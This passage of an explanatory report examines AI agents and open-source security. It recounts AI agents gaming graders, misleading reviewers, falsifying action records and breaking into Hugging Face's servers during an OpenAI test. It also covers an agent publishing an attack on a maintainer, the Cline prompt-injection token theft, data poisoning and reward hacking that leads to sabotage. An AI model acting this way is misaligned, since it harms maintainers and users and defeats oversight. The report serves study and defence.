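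Next, Tan had to get the new version adopted by distributions, the organisations that package Linux and its accompanying software for users. Tan emailed a Fedora developer about it within days. When a memory-checking tool began reporting errors on Red Hat's systems in early March, Tan published a misleading fix, then quietly changed the backdoor to stop the errors and released version 5.6.1. An account named Hans Jansen, which had contributed to xz the previous year, asked Debian to take the update, and other unknown accounts supported the request.

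On 20 March, Collin sent the Linux kernel developers a patch listing himself and Tan as maintainers of the kernel's own xz code. Nothing suggests that Collin meant any harm, but the patch shows how a contributor's standing in one project can carry over to another.

Andres Freund, a developer of the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor because logins on his Debian test systems were using too much processor time. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of about 0.3. He also remembered the memory-checking errors. In his 29 March announcement, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he wrote that he was "*not* a security researcher" and had at first suspected Debian's package rather than xz itself.

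The backdoored release had been public for just under five weeks. It had reached Debian's testing and unstable versions, the Fedora 40 beta, and Rawhide, Fedora's continuously updated development version. Arch Linux and Gentoo had also packaged it, but they set up SSH differently, so the backdoor could not reach it. Freund noted that the distributions that had adopted the release had mostly done so in pre-release versions. Tan asked Ubuntu to adopt 5.6.1 on 28 March, the day Freund privately warned Debian and other distributions.

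Debian withdrew the release that day. Collin then reviewed the project's changes and published clean versions two months later, on 29 May. *xz backdoor* (2024), Collin's account on the Tukaani project's website, confirms that Tan created and signed both bad releases. The signatures were genuine, so checking them would only have shown that the files came from an authorised maintainer.

Review within the xz project failed because the attacker, Tan, had become one of its two maintainers. Reputation failed more completely as a safeguard, because it was how Tan had gained that position. Trying new software in test versions first worked, because it kept the release off most machines long enough for somebody to notice a problem. Public source code also helped, because Freund could compare it with the packaged release and see that they differed. But the discovery depended on one person's curiosity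 about a half-second delay. Tan had already fixed some of the faults that might have drawn attention, and a more carefully written backdoor could have reached many more machines.

### Reputation as a means of attack

In April 2024, two weeks after Freund's announcement, the Open Source Security Foundation and the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, warned maintainers about similar approaches. OpenJS had received a series of emails, under different names, urging it to update a popular project to address unspecified critical vulnerabilities. The senders wanted to become maintainers despite having done little work on the project. OpenJS gave none of them access, and it found a similar pattern in two other JavaScript projects that it did not host. The foundations did not establish who was behind the emails, and the senders may not have intended sabotage. They were easier to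 turn away than Tan because they had applied pressure without first doing useful work.

These cases don't show how common such attempts are. The Minnesota researchers announced their own experiment, and Freund found the xz backdoor by chance. The record omits backdoors that nobody has found and malicious patches that maintainers ignored because they were badly explained or arrived in a busy week.

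The xz case does support the narrower conclusion that patience and plausible work can earn trust. Tan needed nearly 28 months, a steady supply of competent patches and several invented people to complain at the right moments. AI agents reduce the human effort this takes, because they can write the patches and the emails. An attacker would still have to wait months, but nobody would have to spend them working on xz. People have already let agents run contributor accounts. Checking identities would help only if the person behind an account were invented or unwilling to be named.

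If patches become easier to produce, this kind of attack might also become less rewarding. Maintainers who know that an agent can produce two years of tidy fixes may stop handing over projects because of such work, though honest newcomers would then find it harder to earn trust too. AI could also do some of the routine work for maintainers like Collin, who accepted a stranger's help because he had too little from anyone else.

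## Incidents involving AI agents in open-source projects

In February 2026, an AI agent with its own GitHub account published a personal attack on a maintainer who had rejected its code. Other incidents in 2025 and 2026 did more damage. Attackers used developers' own AI tools against them, and agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers. None of the damage in these cases came from a patch that a maintainer had read and accepted.

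### The matplotlib dispute

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. According to Willison (2026), an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun opened a pull request in response to a matplotlib issue labelled "Good first issue", which described a small possible speed improvement. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal AI agents that had come out about two weeks earlier. Shambaugh closed the request, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice. In the post, which 404 Media quoted, the agent also accused him of "gatekeeping" and of deciding that AI agents were not welcome.

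Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, gives two reasons for closing the request. Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, to limit its volunteers' workload, and he had reserved this issue for beginners. He had spent longer finding, measuring and writing up the improvement than he would have spent making the change, so that a newcomer could learn the project. Zig's maintainers coach newcomers for much the same reason, and that effort is wasted on an agent that won't stay.

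The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to be worth merging, whoever submitted it. One commenter replied that Shambaugh could have avoided the drama by rejecting the code on those grounds, but the maintainers reached that conclusion only in discussion after he had closed the request.

The harm was to Shambaugh's reputation and time. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its post. Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. It withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations.

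People still disagree about how far the agent acted on its own. Shambaugh wrote that its owner might have asked for the attack, or told it in advance to retaliate against anyone who crossed it. Alternatively, the attack might have come from the agent's "soul" document, a file describing its personality that both the owner and the agent can edit. The default version tells an agent to have opinions and to be resourceful before asking for help. Shambaugh thought the distinction mattered little, because in either case one person with a hundred agents could now harass thousands of people. A commenter thought it mattered a great deal, and that the owner had very probably arranged the attack on purpose. 404 Media also had reason for caution, because Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had contained a lot of human activity presented as AI behaviour. Nobody had claimed the agent when Shambaugh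 wrote this post, but its operator came forward later.

The commenter has a point, at least for maintainers deciding what to do about such accounts. If an owner ordered the attack, he is harassing someone with a new tool, and banning or exposing him might stop it. If the agent retaliated without being told to, agents with well-meaning owners could attack maintainers too.

Either way, the maintainer faced more trouble for turning down a patch. Pressuring xz's maintainer took several invented people and months of emails, whereas here one agent pressured a maintainer soon after a single rejection. This maintainer didn't give in, but one with less support might have.

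### Accounts that collect accepted changes

Apostol reports in *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* that an AI agent using the name Kai Gritun opened more than 100 pull requests in two weeks. Several projects merged its changes, including Nx, a tool for building JavaScript programs, and ESLint Plugin Unicorn, a set of rules for checking JavaScript code. The agent did not disclose that it was an AI. It emailed maintainers to ask for paid work and cited the merged changes as proof of its competence.

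Socket, a software security company, found nothing malicious in the changes, which had passed human review and improved the projects that accepted them. It was concerned about reputation farming, the tactic of producing a lot of visible activity to look trustworthy. The account also advertised paid help with setting up OpenClaw, so the most likely motive is commercial. It isn't clear who ran the account or how much that person directed it.

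Kai Gritun worked much faster than Jia Tan did at xz, but comparing their speed overstates the danger. Tan needed one project's maintainer to depend on him, and Kai Gritun's small fixes, scattered over many projects, don't create that dependence. They are more likely to impress an outsider, such as an employer or another project's maintainer who glances at the account's history.

Some agents have submitted openly hostile changes. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) describes how Datadog, which sells monitoring software, caught malicious contributions from an AI agent in its open-source repositories. Datadog receives nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, including those from its own staff. It already had a system for detecting malicious ones, but few volunteer projects have anything similar.

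### Releases compromised through AI tools

An attacker who can publish a release doesn't need to get a patch past a reviewer. Many JavaScript developers install software from npm, a public registry. A project publishes there with a token, which works much like a password, so anyone who steals it can release a new version in the project's name. In both the Nx and Cline incidents, attackers stole a token through an automated workflow, a series of steps that runs when someone opens an issue or a pull request.

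**Nx.** In August 2025, attackers exploited a flaw in an Nx workflow to steal the project's npm token, then published malicious versions of several packages. GitLab's *CVE-2025-10894* (2025) describes code that searched users' files, collected credentials and posted them on GitHub under the users' own accounts. In *S1ngularity*, Nx's own account of the attack, Strumpflohner says the attackers published malicious packages for four hours. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, says it was just over five. Nx removed the packages, revoked the token and changed how it publishes releases.

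The workflow flaw was an ordinary programming mistake, and exploiting it did not require misleading an AI system. AI was involved only afterwards, when the malicious code used AI coding tools it found on developers' machines to help search for valuable files. Kurmi calls this the first documented case of its kind.

According to BeyondMachines, researchers at the security company Wiz found more than 1,000 valid stolen GitHub tokens and about 20,000 stolen files in thousands of public repositories. It is less clear how much the AI tools contributed. Ordinary code can also search a disk for credentials, so the attack might have done nearly as much damage without them.

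Cline is a coding agent. In December 2025, its developers added a workflow in which Claude, Anthropic's model, read and sorted incoming GitHub issues. Anyone could open an issue and write text that the model would read. An attacker used prompt injection, putting instructions in an issue title, and the model followed them, which led to the theft of Cline's npm token.

The model was only supposed to sort issues, but its workflow shared stored files with the one that built Cline's nightly releases. An attacker who controlled the issue-sorting workflow could therefore tamper with the release workflow (Willison, 2026). David C's rule on limiting a model's privileges would have prevented this if Cline had applied it to the shared files as well as to the model's official permissions.

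On 17 February 2026, the attacker published a version of Cline's command-line program identical to the previous one except for a step that installed OpenClaw. According to The Hacker News (2026), the version was available for about eight hours, and Cline's extensions for code editors were not affected. Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites about 4,000 downloads. The number of machines may have been lower, because one machine can download a package more than once.

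Cline could have prevented the attack. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* says that a security researcher, Adnan Khan, told Cline about the weakness on 1 January, 47 days before the attack, and that someone else found his demonstration before he published his findings. *Cline CLI unauthorized npm publish installs openclaw* adds that Cline had removed the vulnerable workflow before the attack but had not revoked the token. The attacker's identity and purpose are still unclear.

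Sources also disagree about whether the release was harmful. Cline's account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan), says it delivered no malicious code, since OpenClaw is a legitimate project. A comment posted with the copy of that account shared by skybrian (2026) objects that installing OpenClaw "doesn't seem benign". The comment seems right, because OpenClaw gives an AI agent wide access to a machine and these users had not agreed to that. Still, the attacker could have put something much worse in the same release.

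### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents opened one pull request along the way, but the incident was a server intrusion rather than a harmful change submitted to an open-source project. It is relevant here because no person told the agents to break in.

OpenAI had started the agents to measure their hacking ability. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a target program through a particular vulnerability and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, because nobody could break into the target through the specified vulnerability.

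Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and reasoning for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an internal store of software packages as a message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the findings, attributed roughly 5% to the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

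Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they believed that the automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had not included that check, so they could have just submitted the flags. Instead, they spent days trying to fool the scorer, hoping to find records of other test runs on Hugging Face that would reveal how it worked.

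Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, not to steal answers. They had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. About 60 mainly wanted to understand the scorer or get its code, and about 30 wanted solutions or other agents' records. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's own investigation indicated that the intruders were after the answers to a test. The two explanations overlap, because a record of another agent's attempt might contain both an answer and clues about the scoring. Wijk and colleagues describe the motives as often ambiguous, and they did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

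The agents generally knew that they were exceeding their instructions. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another recognised the attack as malicious and did not join it. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

The agents got in by combining login credentials they had found exposed online with flaws in Hugging Face's software. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets, gained administrator-level access to other systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but that no other customer-facing models, datasets or packages were affected.

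### How close the agents came to a software attack

On 13 July, the agents changed a private Hugging Face source repository and opened a draft pull request. This triggered the repository's automated tests, which ran code that sent a signal over the network. They described the change as temporary diagnostics. Wijk and colleagues list this among the clearest cases they found of agents trying to mislead people. The pull request was closed without being merged, but the agents' code had already run. Human review can't prevent this kind of harm if a project runs a stranger's code before anyone reads it.

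The agents also attacked OpenAI's own software supply chain. In an attack that began on 9 July, one agent placed a program it controlled in the internal package store under the name of a trusted program. It did this to get its assigned target to run the substitute, which would have let the agent complete its task. Any other system that requested the trusted program could also have received and run the substitute, but OpenAI found no evidence that any system did.

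Neither these two episodes nor the other incidents described above involved an AI system putting a backdoor into critical software on its own initiative. The change never entered the private repository, and the substituted program was in a company's test environment, not in software that the public uses. But in the second episode, an agent did tamper with trusted software just to pass a test.

Projects that keep records of how an agent produced a patch should make sure that the agent can't alter them. In the investigation, at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries because agents had found a way to run one command while appearing to run another. The examples that Wijk and colleagues noticed were small, obvious tests, and the agents first had to break out of the environment they were supposed to work in.

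### Detection, and the California lawsuit

According to KQED, Hugging Face on its own detected the intrusion and shut it down, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents probing OpenAI's internal network, and responders found that the agents were using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. On 5 July, after the store had crashed, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the store offline, made repairs and resumed testing two days later. It did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

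Wijk and colleagues' account also has limits. OpenAI defined the period and the questions they could investigate, and it could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any removals that were important to their conclusions. They could not run the model that did most of the hacking. They had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, mostly using GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack.

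On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the lawsuit accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices at issue. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to the reports and stronger safeguards that followed the incident.

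### Why the record favours what people noticed

Most of these incidents became public because something conspicuous happened. MJ Rathbun published its complaint. One maintainer learned that Kai Gritun was an AI agent because the account emailed him. The Nx malware put stolen files in public repositories, and the altered version of Cline installed a program that users could see. A saboteur who used an agent to write one plausible patch with a subtle flaw would leave no such obvious signs.

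The public record can be very misleading about which kinds of incident are common, because people notice conspicuous incidents more often than quiet ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents cause 10 conspicuous incidents and 100 quiet ones in a year, and that people notice 90% of the conspicuous ones and 5% of the quiet ones. The record will then contain nine conspicuous incidents and five quiet ones, so conspicuous incidents will make up almost two-thirds of the reports but only about a tenth of all incidents.

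Companies may not publish the incidents they notice. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more such incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically and investigate the most serious. Volunteer projects have even less reason to write up a suspicious pull request that they closed quickly.

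Publicity can exaggerate the problem. A story about a vengeful AI agent spreads more easily than one about a routine patch. A person can also blame an agent for something they told it to do. Security companies have a commercial interest in describing new threats, although this doesn't make their findings wrong.

The reports also don't count the harmless patches that agents submitted over the same period, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. They can show that a kind of attack is possible and how it worked. To estimate how often models write harmful code, or how often reviewers miss it, researchers need tests in which they already know where the flaws are.

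## Experiments on whether models write harmful code

Researchers can build such a test from an old vulnerability. They delete the code that contained it and ask an agent to rewrite that code from a description of what it should do. They then run ordinary tests to see whether the program works, and replay a known attack to see whether the flaw has come back. These tests measure unintentional mistakes. To study tampering or sabotage, researchers have to poison a model themselves, or give a model an opportunity to misbehave and watch what it does.

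### How often working code has a security flaw

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 450 tasks, three for each of 150 real vulnerabilities: filling in a missing function, writing a missing file, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The instructions never mentioned security. Five of the six agents produced working code on about 90% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 did best on security, but its code both worked and resisted the attacks on only 25.1% of tasks. The other agents did so on between 16.4% and 24.7%. About 72% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working programs were open to attack.

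In one task, Kimi K3 rebuilt the part of a Java program that imports files. It wrote 33 checks, fixed a bug they revealed, and passed all 14 of the researchers' functional tests. But it failed all four security tests because it read uploaded files in a mode that lets a file's author choose what kinds of objects the program creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safer mode from the same library.

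The results don't establish that three-quarters of AI-written code is insecure, because every task came from a place where a human programmer had already made a mistake, and the researchers favoured difficult cases. They also can't show whether people do better, since the original human code failed every security test by design.

The agents did best on memory safety, meaning checks that a program stays within the memory it is supposed to use. With results pooled, the six agents wrote working and secure code on 34% of these tasks, but on less than 1% of tasks where the flaw exposed private information. Wu and colleagues suggest that careful programmers add memory checks out of habit, whereas deciding who may see some data requires thinking about how people will use and attack the program. The memory safety result is mildly good news for Linux, which is mostly written in C, a language where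 memory errors are a leading danger, though 34% is still low.

Four of the agents then repeated all the tasks with one extra sentence asking for secure code:

| Model | Working and secure, no mention of security | Working and secure, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

For three of the four models, the one-sentence reminder made the code much safer and hardly changed how often it worked. These models could evidently write safer code than they did by default. A contributor who forgets the reminder may therefore submit noticeably less safe patches, and a maintainer reading them would have no way to know it had been left out.

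Some failures may be specific to old code. Security experts read 20 failed attempts by each model and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including the flaw. That would happen less with new features. Several of the researchers also work for Alibaba's Qwen team, and Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and task descriptions. That doesn't seem to have given it an advantage, since it ranked in the middle of the models tested.

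An agent can also introduce a flaw outside the code it was asked to write. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) classifies cases in which an agent's work passed its checks but failed to meet the task's security aim. In 41 of these cases (24%), the agent had added a new vulnerability. Some of these vulnerabilities were in configuration files, build scripts and test files that the agent had generated. Reviewers tend to read such files less closely, as the xz attack showed.

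### How AI code compares with human code

To compare people and models fairly on the same work, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, took functions that people had written for open-source projects and had AI assistants write each one again from its short description. They compared 787,562 pairs of human and AI functions using automated scanners, which search code for patterns that often indicate a problem. The AI code had more security warnings than the human code in Python and Java, and more severe ones, but fewer serious memory warnings in C.

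The AI functions were about half as long as the human ones, so there was less code for a scanner to flag. This might explain part of the result in C, but it makes the results in Python and Java look worse. Most of the models were old by the standards of late 2026. The researchers tested a newer one, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks selected for being prone to problems. Scanners reported defects in about two-thirds of its answers and security problems in about a third.

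Scanner warnings are unconfirmed, and the choice of tool can reverse the result. Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Safety*, collected 8,918 C++ solutions to programming-contest problems, 1,695 by people and the rest by three older open models. They ran the programs with tools that report memory errors and other illegal operations as they happen, and found errors in 9.3% of the AI programs and 2.6% of the human ones. After adjusting for program length and for how many tests each program passed, they estimated that AI authorship roughly doubled the odds of an error.

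The researchers also used a model checker, which works through a program's possible runs up to a set limit, including runs that no test has tried. Where it reached a verdict, it reported problems in 60.1% of the human programs and 56.9% of the AI ones. One ordinary scanner flagged 59% of the human programs and only about 30% of the AI ones. Each tool detects different things, and the two that look for actual errors rarely flagged the same programs.

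The runtime errors are the most convincing of these results because they are known to be real. But the comparison included only human programs that the contest had accepted, while the AI programs were first attempts. Adjusting for test results reduces this unfairness but does not remove it.

Comparisons from working projects are more realistic but less controlled. *SWE-chat* (2026) used a scanner to count new vulnerabilities in real code changes. It found 0.47 per 1,000 lines where people had left the coding to an agent, 0.15 where a person and an agent had worked together, and 0.12 where people had worked alone. The small gap between the last two suggests that supervision matters more than whether AI took part. But people may be more willing to leave the coding to an agent on projects where security matters little, so supervision may not explain the whole difference.

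*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compared code probably written by AI with similar human code and again found that the security differences depended on the programming language. Changes involving AI were smaller but needed more follow-up work.

Another rough measure of quality is how often developers revert a change. According to *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's changes, a rate 32% lower than for human changes in the same projects. They reverted changes by another agent, OpenHands, 34% more often than human ones. But the agents and people did different work. Claude Code's changes mentioned fixing bugs more often than human changes, and in a small sample OpenHands typically added almost twice as many lines as people. A low revert rate is also weak evidence that code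 is secure, because developers won't revert a change over a flaw they haven't noticed.

The flaw rate of AI-written code varies with the programming language, the model, the amount of supervision and the code already in the project.

### Copying flaws from nearby code

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested the effect of existing code on five agents. They removed a piece of code at the site of a known memory flaw in a real C or C++ project and asked the agent to replace it. Similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary safety check in one version of the task but not in the other. Everything else was the same.

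The researchers made 20 such pairs of tasks, and each agent tried every version five times. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the flaw in 91 of 100 attempts when the nearby code was safe, and in 42 of 100 when it was unsafe. All five agents did worse with unsafe code nearby, by 25 to 49 percentage points.

These agents look much more secure than those Wu and colleagues tested, but Sun and colleagues used a different standard. They counted a C or C++ attempt as a success if the project compiled and one known attack failed, and did not check whether the new code worked as intended. The difference between the two versions' scores is therefore more informative than either score alone.

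The effect was much weaker when the agents didn't need the nearby code. In a second experiment, they wrote web applications in a folder that also contained unrelated finished ones. Insecure applications in the folder lowered the share of new ones that both worked and were secure by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure applications raised it by 4.4.

Telling the agents to follow the project's style widened the gap in the C and C++ tasks to between 39 and 55 points, while telling them to be careful or to write secure code narrowed it to between 11 and 32. Maintainers usually want new code to match the code around it, but an agent instructed to do this may reproduce an old flaw along with the style.

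When the researchers asked three of the agents to review their own flawed code for bugs, the agents identified the right flaw 70% of the time on average. When asked in separate conversations why they had written the code that way, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere that had the same weakness. But they rarely mentioned a problem without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11.8% of its flawed attempts, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

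The 70% figure may overstate how well self-review works, because the researchers asked only about code they knew to be flawed. An agent that reported bugs everywhere would also have scored well. Still, asking an agent to review its own code takes little effort, and a contributor could do it before sending a patch.

A saboteur could exploit this copying. Sun and colleagues point out that an attacker, a careless contributor or a weaker model could add the first flawed example, and that better agents might then repeat it. They tested only one step, so they don't know how far a flaw would spread in a real project over several years. If it did spread, maintainers would have to look for copies as well as remove the original.

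### Poisoned training data

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker must control a fixed share of a model's training data to plant hidden behaviour in it. People had assumed so, which would have made larger models harder to poison because they train on more data. The paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, was a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

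Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. The researchers then gave the trained models ordinary prompts with and without the trigger.

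A hundred documents were not enough to poison any of the models reliably. With 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it, although the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of the data, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

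The experiment made models write gibberish, not backdoored code. Gibberish is easy to measure, but it is useless for secretly weakening a program because anyone who saw it would know that something was wrong. To plant a backdoor, a model would have to write working code that contained a particular flaw and looked normal. Anthropic says it is unclear whether a small fixed number of documents would be enough to make a model do this, and that earlier researchers had found it harder to achieve than gibberish.

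The researchers also did not test whether the planted behaviour would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a coding assistant. In a smaller experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued its training on clean text. The switching slowly faded, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned text.

In separate experiments, they poisoned this later stage of training, teaching Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. However, few outsiders can add examples at this stage, while anyone can publish a web page that may be used in the earlier one.

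The study therefore removes one reason to think large models are safe from poisoning, but it doesn't test most of the steps needed to get a backdoor into the kernel. BadSeek did write backdoors, but its developer trained it himself and didn't have to sneak anything into someone else's data. Anthropic argues that defenders have an advantage because the attacker must choose the poisoned documents first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model. But defenders have that advantage only if they know roughly what to look for, and a hidden trigger could be almost any phrase.

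### Political terms and DeepSeek-R1

A model can also write worse code in some circumstances without anyone intending it. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model released in January 2025. The company gave the model 50 coding tasks, each with 121 versions of a line describing who the code was for, and ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests.

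With no added description, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers had security flaws. Lawfare reports 16% for a Western open model in the same test. When the description mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2%. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government has banned, also led to significantly less secure code. These details were irrelevant to the coding tasks.

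In the Tibet case, 27.2% of answers were flawed, 8.2 percentage points above the normal rate. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, which is roughly right as a proportion but sounds more dramatic. Each version of the line produced 250 answers, so the Tibet version gave 68 flawed answers, about 20 more than normal. This also seems to be the largest increase among the versions tested, and the largest of many results usually overstates the typical effect. Another AI model judged whether the answers were secure. A person checked 85 of its judgements and found that it identified vulnerable code correctly 91% of the time.

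CrowdStrike sells security products, so the result would be more convincing if someone without a commercial interest had repeated it. The company thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code on purpose. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line may have taught it to associate certain names with bad things, and that this affected its code.

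If that explanation is right, the case is closer to unintentional error than to sabotage. Few patches to a compression library or a kernel would mention Tibet, but a model's flaw rate may also depend on other details that nobody thought to vary in testing. A deliberately planted trigger would be harder to find than these political terms, which CrowdStrike admits were fairly easy to guess.

### From learned cheating to sabotage

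Coding models learn partly by trial and error. The developer sets a task, an automatic test grades the result, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a good grade. A model can therefore learn to satisfy the test without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked whether a model that learned to cheat like this would also misbehave in other ways.

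In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) took a model that had not yet had any safety training, taught it about some ways of cheating on coding tests, and then trained it on real Anthropic coding tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to do harmful things that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time.

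This experiment is the most direct evidence that training can lead a model to sabotage code without anyone asking it to. But the researchers made cheating much more likely than usual by describing the cheats and choosing tasks that allowed them. The experiment does not measure how many released models behave this way.

After ordinary safety training on conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when working as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on those tasks worked better. It still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to much sabotage, plausibly because the model no longer learned to connect cheating with being the sort of system that breaks rules.

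### Cheating that spreads between agents

Models that rarely cheat when working alone may cheat when working alongside other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which agents made 20,111 attempts at programming problems. Each problem normally included one faulty test that correct code would fail. The rules prohibited writing code just to satisfy the tests, and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or report the fault.

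When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of one another's code, and labels showed whether an automatic check had accepted it. Once a teammate's accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too.

Part of the reason seems to be that agents took acceptance as permission. Among agents with no teammates' work to copy, 30 of 68 cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when not told this. But rejecting cheats did not always stop agents who read them from cheating too. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then read them still cheated. This is a problem for open-source projects, which keep rejected patches on public mailing lists and websites where agents can read them.

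The cheating partly carried over to new problems. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% compared with 32%). In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated on it.

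A warning from an honest agent worked best if it came early. 20% of agents cheated after a warning about a cheat that nobody had yet labelled, compared with 82% after the same warning about an accepted cheat. It is therefore better for a maintainer to remove a bad example before merging it than to explain later what was wrong with it.

These agents were not trying to damage anything, and an impossible test puts unusual pressure on them. But real projects also have incorrect tests, and an agent that changes its code to pass one submits a bug. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

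### When a model passes the test

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments. When it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. These results can't rule out rare cheating. A model that cheated 3.5% of the time would still have a 5% chance of not cheating in any of 84 independent attempts. The attempts were also repeats of a small set of problems, so they provide less evidence than 84 different problems would.

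Ruling out a sabotage rate higher than *r* with 95% confidence takes roughly 3/*r* attempts, all without sabotage. To rule out sabotage in more than one patch in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 such attempts. A rate that low could still matter. If a Linux release contained 750 AI-assisted patches, about 5% of the total, and each had a one in 1,000 chance of containing sabotage, the release would be slightly more likely than not to include at least one sabotaged patch.

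The result may not apply to other settings, either. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A project's choice of coding agent might therefore depend on which experiment it relied on.

Google reported another clean result in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Its model did not sabotage safety monitoring when given opportunities to do so, though it had occasionally tried to game its grading during training. These findings are compatible, because a model may take shortcuts to a better score without having any tendency to attack the systems that monitor it. Google was testing its own product, so it had an interest in a good result.

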